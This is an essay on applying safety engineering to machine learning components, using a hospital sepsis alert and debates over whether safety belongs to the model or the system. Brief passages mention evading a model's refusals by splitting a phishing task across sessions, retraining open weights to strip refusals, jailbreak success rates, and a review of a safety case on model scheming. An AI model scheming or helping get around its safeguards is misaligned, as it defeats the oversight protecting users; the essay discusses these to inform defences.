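# Safety engineering of machine learning components in socio-technical systems

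## Safety, components and socio-technical systems

In machine learning, a program takes its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Safety engineering is an older discipline, used to design power plants, aircraft and medical devices so that they rarely hurt anyone. In January 2016 Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, set out to apply safety engineering to machine learning. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) acknowledged that people disagree about what machine learning systems are, but wrote that on every view they are "technological components of larger sociotechnical systems", which "may have to be engineered with safety in mind".

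According to Varshney, some people see machine learning systems as simply tools, others expect them soon to have a general intelligence that surpasses human abilities, and many hold a position in between. The only source Varshney cited for this was a news article, *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), which reported on a debate at a machine learning conference the month before. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of Baidu thought human-level AI was too distant to plan for, and Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted technical, social and legal preparation to start before anyone needed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the audience that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, would be the last invention people ever had to make. Gary Marcus of New York University took a position nearer the middle, arguing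 that people should also prepare for "better AI" because problems of security and risk had already appeared. By Conn's account, the speakers disagreed mostly about when to begin work on safety, and much less about whether to do it.

Varshney's sentence offers a reason to begin that does not depend on who is right about the future. Its first half is hard to deny, since anything people use becomes part of some larger system. The word "may" in the second half is deliberate. Varshney holds that medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing need safety engineering, but that choosing the top story on a news site does not, because a bad choice there does little harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, repeated the claim almost word for word and extended the analysis to surgical robots and self-driving cars. By contrast, Kästner (2025), in the textbook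 chapter *Safety*, counts stress, pollution and the effects of social media feeds on mental health as harms, and so regards safety as relevant to almost every system that uses machine learning.

A model is the trained artefact that turns inputs into outputs, considered without its surroundings. A machine learning component is a model together with the software that connects it to a larger system. A socio-technical system consists of the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. The analyst decides where such a system ends. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of finding hazards, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control.

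### Losses, hazards and the meaning of safety

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss involves something that the system's stakeholders value, such as a life, a building, a clean river, a space mission, a reputation or the secrecy of a file. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In their example, people may die if radioactive material escapes from a nuclear power plant, a town is nearby and the wind blows towards it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the town is, but they can control the escape, so the escape is the hazard. An aircraft in flight might also crash, but flight is not a hazard in this sense because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

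Varshney defines harm more narrowly than loss, counting an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Society sets such thresholds inconsistently. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

Risk is the expected severity of harm, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. This calculation requires known probabilities. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge that they could in principle obtain. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) contrasts a roulette player, who knows the odds, with a guest choosing between two dinner parties, who does not know the odds and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Engineers are in the guest's position more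 often than their calculations suggest. For instance, drivers have been known to go faster in cars with better brakes, and no designer can assign a meaningful probability to how people will respond to a new machine.

Varshney defines safety as the reduction or minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. This definition comes from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson. In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), they collected 24 principles from the safety literature and argued that distinguishing between risk and uncertainty makes important aspects of these principles easier to understand.

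Hansson uses the example of a ship to argue for including uncertainty as well as risk. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen compartments, any four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder who designs a vessel that really seems unsinkable. The calculated probability of sinking is minute, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. On risk alone, the shipbuilder should leave them out. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still include them, because the calculation may be wrong and no calculation can fully correct for that possibility.

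Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, which would make the second half of Möller and Hansson's definition redundant. Varshney mentions this view but keeps the distinction. Another approach is to define safety by a limit. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe when its risk, a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, falls below the level that society tolerates. Hansson's ship would pass that test without lifeboats if the public accepted the calculated risk. Möller and Hansson's definition explains why the ship should carry them, but it gives engineers no stopping point, since there is nearly always some uncertainty left to reduce. In practice, engineers need both a limit at which to stop and a habit of distrusting the calculated risk they compare with it.

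### Why a reliable part can be dangerous

Reliability and safety are different properties, though they are easily confused. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component can satisfy those requirements and still contribute to an accident.

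The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, failed in 1999 even though its landing legs and software both worked as designed. Its descent engines had to shut down the moment it touched the ground, which the software detected using sensors in the legs. The legs also produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The engineers had also arranged for the software to start early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

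*Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, describes the opposite case, an unreliable component in a safe system. A driverless train uses a camera-based model to detect obstacles, and the model sometimes misses them. Other parts of the system reduce the harm these mistakes can cause without making the model more accurate. The train runs on its own fenced track, so obstacles are rare. Doors along the platform edge open only when a train is in the station, and pressure sensors in the train's doors keep them from trapping a passenger the model missed.

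Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. Kästner borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve may be safer.

Engineers call safety an emergent property because it arises from the way the parts of a system interact, not from the parts alone. Dulac and colleagues observe that inspecting a single valve can show how reliable the valve is, but not whether the plant is safe. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from Washington State in which a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks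 arrived. Nobody was hurt, so there was no harm in Varshney's sense, but there was a loss, and nobody could have predicted it by inspecting the cars alone. Kästner goes further and holds that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, though some researchers dispute this.

### How a learned component differs from ordinary software

Older methods of safety engineering treat accidents as the result of parts that break, so they were already poorly suited to ordinary software, which does not wear out. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but the intended behaviour is unsafe in that system. On this account, most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, as with the lander. An investigator can still read those requirements after an accident and find the missing requirement.

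Developers use machine learning when nobody can write down a complete rule for a task, such as recognising a pedestrian or a patient who is about to become critically ill. They supply examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, to reduce its errors on those examples. Specifications for ordinary software have gaps too, so the difference is one of degree. Reliability means meeting a specification, so where the specification is incomplete, developers report accuracy on a set of test cases instead. That accuracy is informative only to the extent that the test cases resemble the ones the model will meet in use.

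The National Academies committee lists further difficulties. A model cannot be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and existing methods have trouble detecting such inputs. The inner workings of a large model are hard to interpret, so engineers cannot inspect them for gaps. An attacker can exploit small weaknesses. One image-recognition model labelled a school bus an ostrich after researchers altered the picture in ways a human eye cannot detect. The committee also compares an error rate of 5 per cent, which it calls excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers can achieve for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts wrong labels and the second counts equipment failures, but it suggests why the committee doubts that better training alone will close the gap.

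The pattern of a model's mistakes matters as much as their number. Engineers can estimate how often steel axles break and can treat one axle's failure as largely independent of the next, but a model's errors tend to cluster. In *Planning for Mistakes*, the train's obstacle detector is right 99.99 per cent of the time on average but consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs. A second copy of the model would miss the same people, and a different model trained on the same data might well miss them too. Installing a spare, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, therefore gives much less protection than it would with axles.

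### A hospital sepsis alert

Many hospitals now use systems that detect sepsis early, and all these ideas apply to them. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but staff in a busy emergency department can easily miss the early signs, which are scattered among vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) describes COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego that continuously examines more than 150 variables for each patient. In a study of over 6,200 sepsis patients, hospital deaths were 17 per cent lower, in relative terms, when staff had the system. This reduction cannot be credited to the model alone, because nurses and physicians acted on its alerts. The evidence on such tools in general is less settled.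 Bhowmik (2026), in *How AI Supports Early Sepsis Detection in ICU and NICU Patients*, cites false alarms, limited testing outside the hospitals where developers built the tools, and uncertain effects on patients' outcomes.

In a hospital that installs an alert of this kind, for example, the patient record system stores each patient's measurements and sends them to the model, which scores how likely the patient is to have sepsis or to develop it soon. If the score passes a set threshold, the record system displays an alert. A nurse sees it, checks on the patient and decides whether to call the doctor. The doctor examines the patient, orders tests and decides whether to start treatment. The model and the software that links it to the record system make up the machine learning component.

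Three other parties affect what happens at the bedside without being there. The vendor trains the model, supplies the instructions and issues updates. The hospital managers buy the product, agree the threshold with the vendor, and decide how many nurses are on duty to answer alerts. The regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the vendor may sell the product and for what use. One real vendor, Bayesian Health, announced in May 2026 that it had received FDA clearance for what it called the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. In September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had approved the device for an add-on payment, which gives managers a financial reason to buy it.

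The most serious loss is the death or lasting injury of a patient who is treated too late. A patient without sepsis can also suffer side effects from unnecessary drugs. Another patient may wait too long for help because a nurse is answering a false alarm. The hospital could lose money and the trust of the people it serves, and a leak from the record system would violate patients' privacy.

The hazard is that a patient with sepsis goes without treatment. Leveson and Thomas would call a case missed by the model one cause of it. The hazard can also arise because a laboratory result reaches the record system late, or because a nurse who has seen twenty false alarms that day dismisses a correct one. If the hospital has kept good records of past cases, its staff can estimate how often some of these events happen and treat them as risks. Until someone checks how the model performs on the hospital's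 own patients, who may be older or sicker than those in its training data, the staff also face epistemic uncertainty.

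## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system around it

Suppose the hospital's alert correctly flags a patient, a tired nurse dismisses it, and the patient dies. Someone who thinks of the model as a tool will ask what the nurse did wrong, while someone who thinks of it as a component will ask who set the threshold that produced twenty false alarms that day and who decided how many nurses would be there to answer them. A developer may ask whether a better model would have raised fewer false alarms. All three may have a point, but each would make different people responsible for fixing the problem.

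### The tool view and the component view

On the tool view, a model is an instrument, and responsibility for harm lies with whoever uses it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Bruno Latour examined the same idea in the gun debate, where opponents of gun control reply that "people kill people" and treat the gun as neutral. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Andrew Ng founded, presents a milder version. The letter calls for an end to harmful applications, such as fake sexual images of real people and unsafe medical diagnoses, but objects to the term "AI safety", arguing that it directs effort at the technology instead of its applications.

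On the component view, safety is a property of the whole system. Proponents of this view and of the tool view agree that a model nobody is using is not expected to cause harm, and that developers should not be expected to certify a model as safe for every purpose. On the tool view, however, users must take care, and the law deals with those who do not. The component view treats users as part of the system, so designers should expect them to be tired, busy and sometimes wrong.

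People had a similar argument about car safety in the 1960s. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that the industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers, traffic enforcement and road design, until Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that carmakers shared responsibility. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people operating a system act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. For example, a nurse who has seen twenty false alarms has some reason to doubt the next one. If the hospital only disciplines that nurse, the next nurse will be in the same position.

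Most advocates of the component view argue against the belief that developers can build safety into the model. Developers of general-purpose models put much of their effort into alignment, training or designing a model to act as its developers and users intend. They also hire people to attack the model before release, a practice called red teaming. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this work "upstream" and contrast it with the "downstream" work of traditional safety engineers, who assess a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop could not agree on a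 definition of safety, but they did agree that it depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

### What a model is not shown

The best-known argument against relying on the model for safety is in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which uses the example of phishing emails. These emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or opening a harmful attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and might mention a project deadline and ask the reader to follow a link. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including for people with an honest reason to send them.

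They make the same case about biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would be about bioengineering in general. They also make it about disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore still help a propagandist, who would add misleading context to its accurate summaries.

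Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that runs a model can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more about a customer's intentions than any single query does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and several other failures. They also want models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. At first they listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader then pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. In a footnote, they accepted the correction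 and used the example to support their own argument, but added that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, while refusing all emails is hard to justify. This concedes a lot, because it means a model can do useful safety work without knowing the context, as long as its mistaken refusals do little harm.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May of that year with *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024), arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other interventions belong in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe finds blanket statements that exclude either one unhelpful. O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about where anyone can recognise harm. A rule against nude images is consistent with both claims. The two essays therefore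 conflict less than their titles do, particularly since Narayanan and Kapoor write that red teaming and alignment are not useless. The remaining disagreement is over how many kinds of misuse resemble nude images, where a blanket refusal sacrifices little, and how many resemble emails, where it sacrifices more, and neither side has counted them.

### Snover's hard disk

Snover (2026), an engineer who had just attended an MIT workshop on Leveson's methods, makes a more sweeping claim in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*: "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot." Snover therefore considers "safe AI" a category error, which ascribes to a thing a property it cannot have, as in "seven is heavier than four."

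Snover's main example is a hard disk. An engineer may know its failure rate without knowing whether it is safe. If it holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the system is unsafe. If the hospital keeps copies in data centres in different regions and switches between them automatically, the same disk is good enough. Copies kept only in Miami data centres would not help if a hurricane hit the city. The same argument applies to models. A program that can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog" will not harm anyone, however intelligent the model inside it. The same model could harm patients if it were used in a diagnostic tool for a rural emergency room with no physician to check it.

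The examples are persuasive, but they do not show that calling a component safe is a category error. When people call a medicine safe, they mean safe for a stated use at a stated dose. The car safety standard ISO 26262 similarly allows for a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse before they know which vehicle will contain it. McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard to do. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in some other arrangement. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which is more complicated than analysing one actual car. Calling a component "safe", then, means that it is safe in all the uses it is likely to meet. That claim makes sense even for a general-purpose model, though nobody may ever be able to show that it is true.

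Snover acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with a disk. Engineers can read a disk's failure rate from its specification sheet and can tell when it is about to fail. They have no such sheet for a model and cannot tell when it is about to make something up. Snover says the most important unsolved problem in the field is turning vague worries about models into usable measurements. Solving it requires studying models, so it is odd that Snover also calls the debate about models a distraction from work on systems.

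### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) develops the component view in more detail. It places systems on a continuum by how much of each is AI and how much is conventional engineering.

At one end, AI "just does perception", as in a self-driving car that also contains plenty of conventional software. Engineers know how that software works but not exactly how the model works, so Bloomfield and Rushby want them to treat the model as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output while the car is running. Even here, the check may need some AI, because perception is difficult without it.

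The next category is systems with one specific purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics. Because the purpose is specific, engineers can list the possible harms, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system has to be. The sepsis alert roughly fits this category. The design should also ensure that no single failure can cause an accident.

In some systems, AI performs most of the functions and the rest is little more than a wrapper. The AI is increasingly a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text for general use. Because the product depends so heavily on the model, people tend to expect the protections to be inside it too. Bloomfield and Rushby think those protections will always let some failures through. In their view, everything a language model produces is a "hallucination", and further training only suppresses the harmful and useless ones. This training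 is bound to be imperfect because the defects are individually rare but extremely numerous. Such a system still needs a check outside the model, which will probably involve more AI. Conventional software can sometimes perform the check. For example, it can confirm that a timetable has no clashes even though it could not have drawn up the timetable.

General-purpose agents are at the far end. They are models that take a series of actions through software with little human direction, and people use them to write programs, deal with customers or book travel. A correct result for such work is hard to specify, and therefore hard to check for. An agent that works as intended can also cause harm if its user wants to build a weapon or break into a computer.

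Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as the share of AI grows, the question shifts from how to use AI safely to how to make AI safe. They take this contrast from Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, who developed it for physical machinery. A modern car may use AI to keep its distance from the car in front, warn of vehicles in the blind spot, stay in its lane and avoid collisions. Winther and Fredriksen count only lane-keeping and collision avoidance as safety functions, and argue that engineers could provide both without AI. Sensors could follow a cable under the road, and radar with a few simple rules could prevent collisions. AI could then safely control cruising speed. If the AI behaved strangely, the collision system would step in, so the car would be unreliable but not dangerous.

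The example also shows that safe use can require extra work, since somebody would have to lay the cable. The arrangement works only if the machine has a separate safety function that the AI cannot disturb, or if a monitor can return control to an older, trusted controller before anything dangerous happens. Whether the monitor has time to do this depends on how fast the machine changes state.

Winther and Fredriksen leave out the interaction between people and AI, which is the source of the hospital's difficulty. The hospital's nearest equivalent to a separate safety function is the monitoring that nurses already did before the hospital introduced the alert. As long as they keep watching patients as closely as they did then, a patient the model misses is no worse off. But if they start waiting for the alert, the model becomes critical to safety, perhaps without any manager having decided that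 it should.

Winther and Fredriksen treat safe AI as part of the safe use of AI, but they would first look for a design that requires little trust in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable. They conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models" and instead engineer systems that use AI safely.

Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that, if a model has huge numbers of rare defects, nobody can show that training has removed them all. The gap between safety targets and test results is also wide. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation or fewer, while tests of language models have found that tens of per cent of attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. But a developer who cannot remove every defect may still remove many. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this in the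 same paper, where they describe internal tuning to reduce hallucinations as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. Developers probably could not do that work if they stopped trying to align models.

### Thin wrappers, shared models and public weights

Engineers developed the component view for systems with many other parts, and how well it applies is less clear when the system is little more than a model. If the outside check is also a model, it may miss the same cases as the model it checks, as a second obstacle detector would on the driverless train. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure and suspect that it could also affect two products adapted from one underlying model. Before anyone relies on the check, somebody has to find out what data the checking model was trained on and where it fails. So at this end of the continuum, safe use of AI depends on detailed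 knowledge of at least one model.

Even a thin wrapper around a model makes a difference to safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming. The reviewers lacked an adequate description of the system the argument covered, so they wrote their own. They concluded that the system relevant to safety was "not just the base model" but also included the prompts, the memory and the software through which the model acts. A model can learn about its situation from all of these, as well as from web access and tool outputs.

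This also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumed that the model would not have the context. That was reasonable for a chatbot in early 2024, but an agent that builds the fake login page as well as writing the email has that context. It may now refuse, though a careful attacker can still get around this by splitting the job between separate sessions.

A general-purpose model may also be part of thousands of products. In most institutions, Singhal writes, an important judgment passes through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. A model merges much of that judgment into a single set of numbers, so a flaw reaches every product at the same time unless something downstream catches it. The NSF workshop report similarly compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. This is a strong reason to work on the model. Its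 developer can correct a flaw once, whereas thousands of product teams would each have to notice and contain it, and many have no safety engineer.

A correction to a shared model, like a flaw, reaches every system built on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that companies may update their proprietary models outside the control of those who build on them, so a system's owner cannot count on running the version its engineers examined. An update that made a model more cautious about medical questions could improve a public chatbot but ruin a hospital's tool.

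McDermid and colleagues propose linking the two kinds of work in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They sketch one with separate modules for the general-purpose model, any model trained for a particular purpose, and the whole system. Joining the modules is a research problem. For example, a developer may report that a model does worse on data unlike its training data, but engineers who want to take a self-driving car from France to Germany cannot learn from that report what they need to know, which is whether the road signs differ enough to send the car on an unsafe path.

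Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone can run the model privately. The developer can no longer monitor queries or suspend accounts, and users can retrain the model to undo its refusals. Downstream defences such as email scanners still work. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. They recommend comparing the two by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. With colleagues, they judged this risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images made without consent.

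Those judgments concerned the models of early 2024. Marginal risk depends on what a new model can do that older ones cannot, so somebody has to repeat the assessment as models improve, and measuring what a model can do mostly means testing the model itself. A developer must decide whether to publish weights before knowing which systems will use them, and cannot take the weights back afterwards. Any harm will still occur in a particular system, as the component view holds, but the developer's last chance to prevent it is a decision about the model.

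### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People on both sides often conflate the claims that safety can be judged only in context, that work on the model is useless, and that work on the model is insufficient.

The case for judging safety in context is strong, because the same email can be marketing or fraud, and the same robot needs different precautions in a care home and a factory. But a few outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in every context, and for those, judging the model's output alone is enough.

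None of the arguments shows that work on the model is useless. Snover wants better measurements of models despite talking of a category error, and Bloomfield and Rushby want better tuning even though they call for an end to aligning models. Kroll and colleagues call good performance on model-level tests necessary for responsible design. If thousands of products share a flaw, that is a positive reason to work on the model.

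The best-supported claim is that work on the model alone is not enough, and the reasons for it are largely independent. An attacker can withhold the context, rare defects survive training, and a correct alert doesn't help a patient if no nurse is free to answer it. Kroll and colleagues extend the claim to the largest general-purpose models, which look like single components but combine a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions. Singhal compares a well-contained model to a gun in a locked safe. The lock keeps out everyone except the owner, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and the owner.

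Work on the surrounding system is not enough by itself either. The hospital's managers need to know how often the model is wrong, and about which patients, before they can choose a sensible threshold or decide how many nurses to put on a shift.

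## What training leaves out and four engineering remedies

An average error rate cannot tell hospital managers which patients a model is wrong about, yet an average is what training reduces. The vendor of a sepsis alert takes records of past patients, each labelled with whether that patient developed sepsis, and trains the model to make its average error on them as low as possible. Statisticians call this principle empirical risk minimisation. The quantity to minimise, for a model h, is:

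Empirical risk = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of records, x₁ is the first patient's measurements, y₁ is that patient's outcome, and h(x₁) is the model's prediction. The loss function L turns the gap between prediction and outcome into a number. The simplest one for a yes-or-no prediction gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the empirical risk the share of records the model gets wrong. "Loss" here means prediction error and "risk" means average prediction error, whereas in safety engineering loss means harm such as death or injury, and risk means expected harm.

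Developers want to minimise the true risk, which is the average loss over every patient the model could be used on, weighted by how likely each patient is. They cannot calculate it because they do not know those probabilities, so they use the empirical risk, calculated from their records, as a substitute. If the records are a random sample of the patients the model will be used on, the empirical risk gets closer to the true risk as the number of records, m, grows. With few records, a flexible model can fit them almost perfectly and still predict badly for new patients, so developers also limit the model's complexity.

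### What the average leaves out

Varshney credits this approach with many successes and accepts that it addresses the risk part of safety. His objections concern epistemic uncertainty and the meaning of L.

The training data may not match the setting where people use the model. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some employees had joined when IBM bought their company, under contracts that required them to stay for a fixed period. Features related to those contracts predicted who would stay, but only until the period ended. Statistical corrections exist for such mismatches, but they require some knowledge of the new population, which is sometimes unavailable.

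Rare cases may be missing from the data. One IBM employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the records was similar. A model will still produce a prediction for such a person, but the prediction comes from assumptions built into that type of model, not from evidence.

A model's average performance is also a less reliable guide to its results when it makes only a few decisions. A news site can judge its model over billions of clicks, but a small clinic may use a model on a handful of patients, whose results could be much worse than the average.

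Finally, the loss function usually ignores how much each error harms people. The simplest loss function treats a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm. Developers can give the missed case more weight, but they first have to decide whose harm to count. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on solar panel loans for poor households in rural India, where a surname strongly indicates religion and caste. A lender concerned only with repayment would have kept surnames in the model because they improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points, even though they made the decisions less fair.

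### Two models with similar averages

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models. Ninety-nine per cent of its patients are common cases and 1 per cent are rare ones, such as people with an unusual immune disorder. The lowest achievable error is 1 per cent for common patients and 2 per cent for rare ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common patients | 1% | 2% |
| Error on rare patients | 60% | 2% |
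| Average error | 1.59% | 2% |
| Worst ratio to the best achievable error | 30 | 2 |
| Worst difference from the best achievable error | 58 points | 1 point |

Model A's average error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.59%, compared with 2% for Model B, so minimising the average selects A. Among 10,000 patients, A makes 159 errors, 60 of them on the 100 rare patients. B makes 200 errors, but only two on rare patients.

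A could be the right choice, because it makes 41 fewer errors and does less harm overall if every error is equally harmful and the mix of patients is as expected. But small mistakes in those assumptions reverse the result. B makes fewer errors on average if rare patients make up more than about 1.7 per cent of the total, rather than the expected 1 per cent. B also does less harm if an error on a rare patient is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as one on a common patient. A hospital installing the alert for the first time is unlikely to know either figure that precisely.

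Small numbers of patients make the problem worse. If a clinic sees 20 patients in a month and two happen to be of the rare kind, A's expected error that month is 6.9 per cent, more than four times its average.

### Designing the hazard out

Möller and Hansson grouped ways of achieving safety into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Varshney looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

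Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when engineers fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. Varshney's counterparts in machine learning are models that people can read and models that use only features that cause the outcome. The IBM team chose a model it could write out as a list of rules, and it discovered the pattern in the acquired company's contracts by reading those rules. Causes also mattered because IBM wanted to keep employees, for example by raising salaries, and changing a feature that is only correlated with resignation would not help.

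The comparison with hydrogen is slightly too favourable, because a readable rule helps only if someone recognises the problem in it, and the hazard remains until they remove the rule. Accuracy may also fall, at least on data that resemble the training data. Learning causes is harder still. The National Academies committee notes that the methods often need controlled interventions, in which researchers change one factor and observe the result, but a hospital, for example, cannot delay antibiotics for some septic patients to improve its data.

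Of the four strategies, this one is the hardest to apply to today's large models, because nobody can read billions of parameters as a list of rules. Researchers can explain an output afterwards, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most affected it. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that such an explanation is not the rule the model uses, so it cannot make the design inherently safe. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 300 papers, found that designers mainly use these techniques to improve a network, not to support a safety assessment. The National Academies committee also considers it infeasible to scale existing methods of mathematical verification to the large general-purpose models known as foundation models.

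Engineers can still avoid using the large model for the dangerous decision. Mohseni and colleagues mention splitting a task among smaller algorithms with narrower functions. A hospital might use a short, readable scoring rule to trigger the alert and a language model only to summarise the patient's notes.

### Safety reserves

A bridge designed for 10 tonnes that can hold 30 has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes. Varshney's version protects against something the developers do not know about how people will use the model, represented by θ. In the hospital, θ could be the mix of patients. R(h, θ) is the model's risk for a given θ, and R⋆(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could have achieved if the developers had known θ. They then choose the model h that makes one of these two quantities as small as possible:

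Largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) ÷ R⋆(θ)

Largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) − R⋆(θ)

For the two models above, the extreme cases are a hospital with only common patients and one with only rare patients. A's ratio is 1 in the first hospital and 60 ÷ 2, or 30, in the second. B's ratios are 2 and 1. B is the better choice under both formulas here, but in other cases the formulas can disagree. An error of 1 per cent where 0.1 per cent was achievable gives a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.9 percentage points. An error of 40 per cent where 20 per cent was achievable gives a ratio of only 2 but a difference of 20 points, which means 20 more wrong predictions per hundred patients. If each error does the same harm, the difference is the better measure.

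Varshney and Alemzadeh extend the idea to fairness by requiring that the risk of harm for a protected group, such as a religious minority, be at most 5/4 of the risk for everyone else. Model A would fail that test badly if the rare patients were such a group. If this is the only rule, a developer can satisfy it by making the model worse for everyone else.

A reserve requires a list of the conditions that might arise and enough data on each to estimate both risks. It offers no protection against unlisted conditions. It can also reduce performance too much in ordinary use. The National Academies committee warns that a single model built to withstand every condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests combining several models or switching between them.

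The list of conditions for a general-purpose language model has no obvious end. A hospital that uses the model for one task can write a shorter list and ask the vendor for both the average error rate and the error rate in the worst group.

### Declining to answer

Electrical fuses, boiler valves and the dead man's switch on a train keep a system safe when something fails. The usual counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, in which the model flags cases it cannot predict reliably and a person decides them instead. It is difficult to determine which cases the model should flag.

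A classifier separates possible inputs with a decision boundary, for example with septic patients on one side and everyone else on the other. Developers often have the model decline to classify inputs near the boundary, where its confidence is lowest. Varshney considers this reasonable where there are plenty of data, because the boundary there runs through the region where the two groups overlap, and a patient close to it is hard to classify. In a region without data, only the model's built-in assumptions determine where the boundary runs, so a patient's distance from it indicates very little about how hard that patient is to classify.

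A hypothetical model calculates the probability of sepsis from a single laboratory value, x, as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x−5)). The decision boundary is at 5, and all the training patients had values between 0 and 10. For an ordinary patient with a value of 5.5, the model gives a probability of 62 per cent, so it declines to judge. If someone leaves out the decimal point and enters 55, the probability is practically 100 per cent, so the model does not decline, even though the value is far outside the training range.

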